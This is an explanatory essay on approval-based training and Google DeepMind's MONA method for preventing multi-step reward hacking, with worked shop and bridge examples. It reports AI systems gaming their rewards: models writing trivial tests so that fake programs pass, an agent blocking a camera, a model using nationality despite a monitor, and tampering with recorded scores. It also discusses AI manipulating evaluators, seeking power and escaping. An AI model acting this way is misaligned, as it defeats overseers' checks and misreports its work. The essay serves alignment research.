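But she does need to know everything relevant that the AI knows. If the AI has read a note that places the diamond in box B and she has not, she will approve of the wrong box. Someone who judges results can open the boxes, just as anyone can read the shop's December figures without knowing what the adviser knew in January. Approval therefore takes less knowledge than judging a distant future in advance, but often more than judging a result that has arrived.

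The ratings must also reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge is safe. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur will drive across, because driving is probably the best action. To prevent this, Hugh could reward driving only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He could also give a fatal crossing a very low rating and deduct only a little for unnecessary caution.

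| Rating rule | Action | If the bridge holds | If it collapses | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action gets 1 | Drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action gets 1 | Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Rating reflects the consequences | Drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Rating reflects the consequences | Wait | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Under the second rule Arthur waits. But Hugh's rating is now an estimate of how good an action's results will be. Christiano accepts this, and says that Hugh should rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences.

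### Trusting work without seeing results

Ought (2022) makes a case for approval that depends less on forecasting the result of each action. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its parts and the plan for unfolding it were well understood, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can likewise define the question, search for studies, discard irrelevant or badly designed ones, and summarise the rest. An evaluator can check each step without waiting to see whether the supplements help.

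Ought's method is to break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, then train AI systems on people's demonstrations and feedback for each. Ought argues that this would let AI help with work whose results are slow or impossible to collect, such as decades-long forecasts or public policy decisions. The method would also leave the AI no outcome measure to game.

One of Ought's examples is an AI that advises a business. Developers could train it on the company's returns, or on a supervisor's judgment of each decision before it is carried out, made after a thorough evaluation with AI tools. A compromise is to have people pick out the sensible decisions and let a program that predicts long-term results choose among them. This might help the shop owner if she regarded discounts and faster delivery as equally sensible. But she rated discounts 8 and delivery 5, so she would probably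 have ruled out delivery before the program could choose it.

The telescope resembles Ouchi's tin-can factory, because engineers know how the parts produce the result. People know much less about which steps lead to good results in public policy, so an evaluator who checks the steps is still relying on a theory that may be wrong. Ought also concedes that training a whole system on one measure of success almost always does better by that measure. Vision and language systems trained as a whole outperformed those designed in separate parts. Ought hopes that future systems might reject changes that make their parts harder to understand. A commenter on Ought's post asked why the people running such a system would build in that rule when under strong pressure to improve its results.

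### Turning approval into reward

Ngo's first objection, a practical one, is that an evaluator who judges actions in advance has to foresee every mechanism she wants the AI to use. Ngo thinks AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to reach its level of play if its developers had first needed to understand the merits of each move. The same problem arises in ordinary work, such as sending an email. An evaluator who judges outcomes can wait and score the reply, but one who approves actions has to decide at once.

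His next objection is that myopic training on good approval does not necessarily produce a short-sighted AI. Suppose the true rewards are known. The most useful rating of an action is then its value, usually written Q(s, a), which is the return expected from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. An AI trained to predict these ratings has to work out where each action leads, as does an AI trained on the rewards themselves, so both have reason to plan far ahead.

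Ngo also shows that any set of approval ratings has an equivalent reward. The value of an action is the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over the states that might come next. Moving the last term to the other side gives

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

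Let Q be an evaluator's ratings, whatever they are based on. If the ratings are bounded and γ is below 1, the first equation has only one solution for any given reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning on R would therefore arrive at exactly these ratings as its values, and the AI would choose the same actions as one that always took the highest-rated action. Using the ratings themselves as rewards would count the future twice, as with the sales assistant that never stopped talking. The subtraction prevents this by removing the part of each rating that the next rating will count again.

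The conversion does not correct the ratings. Suppose the owner rates the adviser in January and again in November, when she can see how many customers remain. In November she rates the best available advice 4 if the shop has used discounts and 5.5 if it has used faster delivery. Since the year ends there, γ can be 1.

| January's advice | January rating | Best November rating | Equivalent reward in January | Return for the year |
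|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 8 | 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Faster delivery | 5 | 5.5 | 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 + 5.5 = 5 |

The returns equal the January ratings, so the adviser still recommends discounts. By November the owner knows that discounts worked badly, but the equivalent reward includes a bonus of 4 for discounts, which exactly offsets the drop in her rating. If she removed the January rewards and kept only the November ratings, the adviser would recommend faster delivery, because she rates it 5.5 and discounts 4. Ngo thinks the real benefit of ordinary reinforcement learning is that it allows this kind of correction. A developer can judge a speech after the audience has reacted, or a business idea after someone has tried it. An exact conversion gives up that benefit, and he acknowledges that it also makes learning harder, because the AI has to work out again which actions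 deserve credit.

### Can an evaluator refuse what a reward would encourage?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that giving approval is the harder task for the evaluator if she could have specified the right reward, that perfect approval can be turned into perfect reward, and that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking. But he still favored approval because people cannot in fact specify rewards well. He argued that a small mistake in a reward can encourage a catastrophe, while a small mistake in approval is unlikely to. For example, a person asked to approve each turn of the wheel would not have let the CoastRunners boat circle its lagoon.

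Mathematically, evenly sized errors do about the same harm in both cases. If every rating is wrong by at most δ, the highest-rated action is at most 2δ worse than the best one, and over a long task these losses add up to at most

2δ + 2δγ + 2δγ² + … = 2δ / (1 − γ)

If every reward is wrong by at most δ, the AI misjudges any policy's return by at most δ/(1 − γ), and the policy it chooses is worse than the best by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The bound is the same, so Shah's claim has to depend on the kinds of mistakes people make. The claim is plausible for the boat, where the designers overlooked a loop that anyone watching would have noticed, but less plausible for a proposal that looks reasonable and does harm years later.

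Ngo replied that an evaluator watching closely enough to disapprove of the circling could also have given it a negative reward. He also doubted that approval would stop an AI from seeking power. Suppose an evaluator wants an AI to collect berries and approves of whatever she expects to produce more of them. If she realises that gaining money or influence would help, she will approve of that too. Shah answered that the evaluator would disapprove once she saw the AI trying to take over the world to get berries.

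Alex Turner, who also joined the discussion, thought the conversion was not enough to support Ngo's conclusion. Even if every action were scored at random, some reward would make the highest-scoring actions optimal, yet nobody expects random behaviour to be an attempt to gain power. The safety of approval depends on how people actually give it. Turner argued that an approval-directed AI would become dangerous only if many separate judgements all favoured steps towards the same dangerous plan.

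Ngo thought this could happen through manipulation. He imagines an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the evaluator has to predict the rest. If she predicts it in detail, the propaganda may influence her before the AI has written it. If she predicts it only roughly, she cannot reward plans that depend on details, such as ordering the right bolts months before assembling a rocket. An evaluator might foresee the bolts but not the persuasive passages, though Ngo considers this unlikely because engineering usually depends more on exact details than persuasion does. This is his most speculative argument. An editor can judge an opening chapter from an outline, which contains little that could manipulate her.

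Ngo and Shah agreed that the conversion is valid, and they agreed on the drawbacks of approval. Ngo also accepted that judging plans lasting decades would require predictions, since nobody can wait that long to give feedback. They did not settle whether people are less likely to make dangerous mistakes when they judge actions than when they specify rewards. Shah thought they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge an action without estimating how good its consequences are. He gave the example of killing one person to give their organs to five others. Most people reject this, and he thinks they do so without working out the consequences.

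If Shah is right, approval can be a different target. Suppose a shop's adviser proposes hiding the button that closes an account. An owner who judged the plan only by how many customers she expected to keep would approve it, but one who thought it dishonest would refuse even if she were sure it would work. Her ratings could still be converted into an equivalent reward, but that reward would include a penalty for dishonesty, which a count of customers would leave out. In the choice between discounts and delivery, where she cares only about the result, her approval is an outcome reward based on her forecast rather than the figures.

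### Help from other AI systems

In Christiano's proposal, the evaluator has to know what the AI knows, which becomes harder as AI systems become more capable. He suggests letting AI systems help the evaluator. An assistant could read all the research on customer loyalty and point out that discounts tend to attract bargain hunters, changing the owner's rating before the adviser learned from it. The owner could then use the improved adviser to help her judge its successor. In each round of this approach, called iterated amplification, a person working slowly with several AI assistants judges a single AI that works quickly, so the evaluator stays ahead of the system in training even if both surpass an unaided person. In debate, a related method, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and each helps the judge find faults in the other's argument.

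Ngo considers amplification important but does not see why it favours approval, because a stronger evaluator could judge outcomes better too. Christiano raises other doubts in *Abstract approval-direction*. The evaluator and her assistants might have only a week or so to consider an example, and he leaves open whether she would then be well enough informed. Training also favours proposals that earn high ratings, so merely reading one might distort her judgement. Some researchers regard this as a fatal flaw. The assistants could also share her mistake. For example, an assistant that had learned about shops from the same articles as the owner might be equally keen on discounts.

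In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examines Holden Karnofsky's version of the proposal. He concludes that its safety rests on the same rule as MONA's, that training must not depend on the real-world results of the AI's actions. For example, an AI could think for five hours without internet access and then propose an email. An evaluator would score the proposal without sending it, and training would use that score to adjust only those five hours of thinking. The evaluator would not need to know what the AI had been thinking, so "supervising process" in this version does not mean supervising the AI's reasoning.

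Byrnes describes an AI that does something subtly manipulative or gains power without anyone noticing, and is then rewarded for the good results. Under Karnofsky's rule, those results cannot affect the score. The AI can still learn to make its proposals look better than they are, and its explanations might gradually turn into disinformation, but Byrnes thinks this is much less serious than manipulating people into helping it escape.

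Byrnes is more worried about what the AI comes to want. To predict an evaluator's score, the AI has to predict what she expects to happen, and her expectations are somewhat related to what will actually happen. An AI that cared about the distant future might therefore score as well during training as one that cared only about its next score. The difference might show only in a new situation where the AI saw a chance to act on its own wishes, and a low score would then come too late to correct it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and Byrnes thinks the rule does little to prevent it.

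Byrnes also expects the rule to make highly capable AI much less useful. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This might be an excellent question, but an evaluator who had not followed the project could hardly tell. Because the AI is rewarded only for her score, she would have to pick out that question from a thousand or a million similar ones that would not advance the design, not just recognise it as reasonable. The AI would miss moves like AlphaGo's move 37 for the same reason. Byrnes allows that the rule may not make the AI systems of the time less useful, and may even make them more useful. He also allows that he may have missed good replies. His bolt example seems too pessimistic for an AI that has already learned from human writing how engineers work, since it might ask useful questions by habit,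 even if the score did not single them out.

Byrnes returned to the subject in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). He does not expect iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), Christiano's training method, to produce very powerful AI, but he thinks the idea of approval may be worth saving. An AI that wants a high rating in the future might brainwash the person rating it. If it instead judged its plans by what that person thinks now, it would reject the plan, because she does not want to be brainwashed.

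Abram Demski, whose analysis Byrnes follows, identified two problems with this in 2018. A person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so no human could check all of an AI's plans, and a learned imitation of the evaluator would have to do it. Nobody knows how to make sure that the imitation's judgments match the evaluator's in new situations. The imitation would also be limited to the evaluator's knowledge, so it could not judge a plan that depended on physics she had never heard of.

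Byrnes's evidence that the idea can work comes from human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to trick that friend into thinking him honest, even if the trick would certainly succeed, because he can imagine what the friend would think of it. Imagined approval can therefore guide a capable mind, but Byrnes does not know how to build this into an AI. A commenter pointed out that nothing corrects imagined approval if it departs from what is good.

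## Does training on approval prevent reward hacking, and at what cost?

Shah and Ngo had no experiments to settle their argument about approval. Shah and six colleagues at Google DeepMind later tested a method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). In their tests, MONA prevented reward hacking that takes several steps. It doesn't prevent reward hacking that takes a single step, and it keeps the AI from learning good strategies whose merits the evaluator can't see.

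### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues replace the later rewards of ordinary training with A₁, the evaluator's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. The AI learns to choose the action that maximises, on average,

ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + A₁

The method is aimed at multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps that earn the high score only in combination. Suppose the shop's adviser proposes in January that anyone who opens a monthly email should count as a loyal customer. From February it could raise the count by writing catchy subject lines. The owner sees no trick, but no particular merit in the change either. Here are some invented scores, with no discounting:

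| January proposal | Owner's approval | Later reward | Score in ordinary training | Score in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep counting purchases | 6 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Count opened emails | 5 | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Ordinary training includes the owner's approval but still teaches the adviser to change the measure. MONA avoids this without the owner having to detect anything. But if she had rated the two proposals equally, MONA would not have taught the adviser to prefer either, and the adviser would have kept whatever habit it started with.

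Farquhar and colleagues state the idea as a theorem about incentives. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a score that the action is trained to maximise. In ordinary training, January's advice affects February's state, which affects March's, and January's advice is trained to maximise every later reward as well as its own. The adviser therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. MONA trains January's advice only on January's scores, so the adviser has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval.

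A MONA agent can still gain approval by making its proposal look better than it is, and the theorem does not rule this out.

### An earlier method for protecting approval

Other DeepMind researchers, including Ngo, had already worked on the problem of an AI interfering with the approval it receives. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) also trained each action only on its own approval, but they pointed out that this isn't enough if an action can change the score the system records. In their solution, the AI picks two actions independently using the same policy, carries out one, and asks the evaluator about the other.

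Suppose an AI can do its work, which the evaluator rates 5, or tamper with the scoring system, which she rates 1. Tampering adds 10 to the next score the system records. The AI currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action the evaluator rates | True approval | Average recorded score if the AI also carries out this action | Average recorded score if it chooses the two separately |
|---|---|---|---|
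| Work | 5 | 5 | 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 |
| Tamper | 1 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |

In the usual arrangement, tampering appears 6 points better than work. Decoupling adds the extra points equally to both ratings, so work rates 4 points higher than tampering, which is the true difference. The evaluator doesn't need to know that tampering is possible. Uesato and colleagues proved that, with decoupling, the average training update is the same as it would be without tampering. In a simulated 3D world, their agents avoided tampering, while standard agents did not.

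The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, so it would fail if an AI could raise the evaluator's rating of tampering more than her ratings of other actions. It also assumes that she knows the environment well enough to approve of the right actions. Having her rate each proposal before the AI carries it out is a simpler way to get the same protection, but the AI then has to wait for her.

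### An AI that writes its own tests

In MONA's first experiment, a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the expected output, and another model graded whether they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program, which earned a reward for the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The grader had no instruction to check whether the tests covered the problem well. This resembles work whose quality is so hard to measure that the developer has to rely partly on the AI to define success.

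The researchers trained ten models by ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same scores. The only difference was whether the reward for the program also counted towards the tests. To leave room for improvement, they told the model to act as a bad programmer.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary models were writing trivial tests. Asked to sort a list of numbers, one wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function, which took eight more characters and lowered its score by 0.016 points under the length penalty. Over the whole experiment, the ordinary models scored higher than the MONA models on their own tests but lower on good tests that the researchers had held back, so a developer who saw only the first set of scores would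 have picked the wrong method.

It is less clear why the MONA models wrote good tests. If the grader scored only correctness, ten copies of an easy test would score as well as ten varied ones. Lindner, one of MONA's authors, told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that the grader probably slightly favored thorough tests despite its instructions, and that the team never tried a grader that checked correctness alone. He considers this preference realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd. The experiment therefore supports MONA when preparing a trick looks a little worse to the evaluator than honest work, but provides less evidence about cases where the two look the same.

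Some models also gamed the tests within the second step by writing programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. MONA isn't designed to stop this. The length penalty discouraged it, because such programs are long.

A second experiment, on loan decisions, had a similar result. Ordinary training produced a model that used applicants' nationality despite a monitor meant to prevent this. The MONA model did not use nationality and scored about as well as is possible without using it.

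### Blocking the camera

For longer tasks, the researchers used a much simpler world. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner, and is supposed to push one box into the hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can then push both boxes into the hole. If the proper solution takes 6 steps and the trick takes 20, the proper solution scores 0.94 and the trick scores 1.80.

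The researchers calculated the best policy for putting in just one box. An action's approval was the expected return from following this policy afterwards. Because the policy never attempts a second box, blocking the camera earns no extra approval.

They then varied the training horizon, h, which is the number of steps over which training passes rewards back. In simplified form, the agent maximises

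r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(h−1)r_h + A_h

where A_h is the evaluator's estimate of the prospects after h steps. With h = 1 this is MONA, and when h covers the whole task it is ordinary reinforcement learning. The formula has the same form as bootstrapped return, the reward so far plus the reward still expected. If the shop owner chose a horizon of six months, December's count would affect how training scored the advice from July onwards, but earlier advice would depend on her approval.

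With a horizon of 1 and accurate approval, the agent put one box in and stopped. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few steps. In a version with a neural network, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0% and 99.9%. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took these figures from data DeepMind had released rather than from a new training run.

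The researchers also started one agent from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behavior in about as many training steps as it took to teach a new agent the task. This is evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the behavior.

Adding random errors to the approval made short-sighted agents less competent, and they needed a longer horizon to finish the task. But some horizons were still long enough for agents to finish the task and too short for them to use the trick. Lindner told Filan that anything from about 5 to 15 steps worked, and that noise did less damage than he had expected. With very noisy approval, however, agents avoided the trick less well than agents with no approval.

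Random noise is a mild test, as Lindner acknowledges, because it is unlikely to favour a dangerous plan consistently. The shop owner, by contrast, overrates discounts every month, so an adviser trained with MONA would learn to recommend them. A longer horizon could correct her mistake only if it were long enough for the adviser to be rewarded when customers stay.

Developers can choose a safe horizon by counting the steps in a trick only if they have already thought of the trick. The researchers knew the trick when they changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, which made longer horizons safe. A longer horizon also does not always improve results. In an example that Lindner described, one path has rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other has −1, 10 and −100. An agent that adds up the rewards over one step or all three chooses the first path, which has the higher total,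 but an agent that looks only two steps ahead chooses the second.

| Horizon, without approval | First path | Second path | Path the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | −1 | First |
| 2 steps | −9 | 9 | Second |
| 3 steps | 91 | −91 | First |

The agent that looks one step ahead does well by luck, while the one that looks two steps ahead does terribly. A short-sighted agent could also begin a multi-step reward hack by chance, if the first step looked good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore could not prove that MONA rules out any class of reward hacks, but they think an agent is much less likely to find such a hack by accident than by being trained for it.

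### Six ways to produce approval

In the camera experiment, approval came from a policy that the researchers had calculated using the true goal. A real developer has to get approval from another source. Farquhar and colleagues describe six, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The later ones depend more on the results the AI achieves.

| How the evaluator produces approval | In the shop | What limits it or can go wrong |
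|---|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task after this action | The owner asks whether the plan would help if she ran the shop until December | The AI learns only plans that she could carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action is if the AI continues, without seeing what it does | She asks whether the plan will help the adviser keep customers | The AI learns only plans whose value she can see |
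| She asks a better forecaster | A research firm predicts how many customers will stay | The forecast may count on a trick without mentioning it |
| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | She runs the shop until December and counts the customers | The AI may steer her into completing a trick without noticing |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | The adviser runs a simulated shop until December | Any trick that works in the simulator earns approval |
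| The AI finishes the task in reality | The adviser runs the real shop until December | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main language-model experiments. It allows more than the first method does, because people can often recognise a good plan that they would not have thought of.

They tested a version of the fourth in the loan task. After each first step, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the first step. Training was still myopic, but reward hacking returned. The AI learned to influence the copy, and nationality again affected the decisions.

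The shopping chatbot became more honest when evaluators saw a simulated outcome before rating it, but its fault differed from the one in the loan task. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings gained from a single exaggerated reply, which MONA would not prevent. The simulated outcome exposed the exaggeration, and the chatbot could not change whether the television had 8K resolution. In the loan task, the AI's own text influenced the decision that produced the score, so a good score could result from the trick. Hindsight is therefore more trustworthy when the AI cannot influence how good the outcome looks. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep foresight for AI systems that far surpass people, and to deal with single misleading replies by giving evaluators better help.

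Filan and Lindner explored a subtler weakness of the third method. The evaluator might reward a plan because she correctly predicts that it will lead to a high score, without knowing how the AI will get it. If she doesn't foresee the high score, she won't reward the plan for it, and if she foresees both the score and the trick behind it, she will disapprove. Lindner thinks the first case is less likely than the other two, but agrees that a prediction market could produce it, since traders are paid for predicting the result correctly.

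Filan's example is an AI that sets up another optimiser, such as a program or a company, to pursue a target. Suppose the shop's adviser recommends hiring an agency and paying it for every customer who stays. The owner can be confident that more customers will stay, but she can't tell whether the agency will achieve this by improving service or by making accounts hard to close. If she approves the plan because she expects more customers to stay, she has brought the outcome reward back into her approval. Lindner had no general answer to this, and a ban on creating optimisers would be hard to apply because so many ordinary arrangements count as optimisers.

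Heath tried approval from a learned judge made of two simple classifiers. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, the other predicted whether it would lead to blocking the camera, and he used the difference as approval. The best version produced no reward hacking, but only 11.9% of games ended as intended. He had trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings once. The agent could hardly push a box, so it had little chance of blocking the camera with one, and the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the approval prevented it. The judge also learned from examples of camera blocking, and a developer would not have such examples of reward hacking in the situations MONA is meant for.

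### What the evaluator gives up

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary training because it isn't designed to maximise total reward. This can make the AI better when the measure is wrong, as in the programming task, but the lower reward means worse performance when the measure is right. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have struggled to find AlphaGo's move 37, although Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks a top player might have approved of it.

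In principle, the AI can still surpass its evaluator. Suppose the owner could accurately predict how the year would end if she took a given piece of advice and then made all later decisions herself. An adviser that picked the option with the best forecast each month would do at least as well as she would alone, because her own choice is always one of the options. Farquhar and colleagues prove this, and also that MONA finds the best possible policy if approval equals each action's true value under that policy. Both results require accurate forecasts. If the owner overrates discounts, her adviser could do worse than one that copied a competent shopkeeper.

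Lindner is optimistic because he often recognises a good research proposal he would not have thought of himself. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study also thought they recognised good proposals, but their guesses hardly predicted which ones would work. How far an AI can surpass its evaluator probably depends on the field. Filan suggested measuring this in Go by training one program on the approval of another that plays like a strong amateur, and seeing how much stronger the first becomes.

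Protection also depends on the size of each step. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the evaluator can judge accurately and in which the AI could not do unacceptable harm. Lindner gives the example of judging a research agent's approach after an hour of work instead of its result after a day. For very capable systems, the safe step might be too short to be useful. One of the team also suggested letting the supervisor of a computer-using AI see the next screen after each action, as a small exception to the rule against using observed results. This should be safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

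Even with small steps and good approval, MONA only removes an incentive. An AI that acquired long-term goals some other way could still pursue them. Farquhar and colleagues credit this concern largely to Ngo.

In early 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could do limited harm and it was usually enough to watch for reward hacking and correct it. The exception was a developer who could not tolerate even rare hidden failures and did not trust a monitor to catch them. They warn that training against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because the bad behaviour that survives is the kind the monitor misses.

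The advice leaves developers with a difficult decision about when to switch to MONA. MONA is most valuable when they can't see the model's tricks, but then they also can't see what they would gain by accepting its drawbacks. They might learn of the benefit only indirectly, for instance if programs written by a MONA-trained model turned out to cause fewer faults a year later.

### Tests and uses since then

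The three main experiments were designed to make reward hacking appear, so they don't show how common it is or how much MONA would reduce performance in ordinary work. In a fourth experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this strategy but never settled on it, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

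A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' post asked whether an AI evaluator could just choose the actions itself. The team answered that training had improved their models on the true measure beyond what the same model could do at the start. That is encouraging, but some of the feedback came from running programs and checking loan decisions, so the improvement did not come only from the evaluator's judgement. The team also said they had tried more realistic tasks and found it hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work, with or without MONA. They expected this to have become easier since then, but most of them had moved on to other projects.

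Lindner's closest example of MONA in everyday use is the ordinary training of chatbots on human preferences, which he calls "kind of MONA already" because it typically optimises each reply on its own. It therefore shares MONA's weakness, and a chatbot can still learn to flatter people within a single reply.

Some recent methods for training agents on long tasks depend on observed results in the way MONA forbids. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-estimates the value of each step using information available only after the task has ended. *ProCredit* rewards a step for the progress that its checks detect afterwards. This approach attracts developers because, in *ProCredit*'s tests, crediting progress to the step where it occurred improved performance, while adding the same progress only to the agent's total score did not. If an agent learned to pass one of those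 checks without making real progress, the step that did so would still get the credit.
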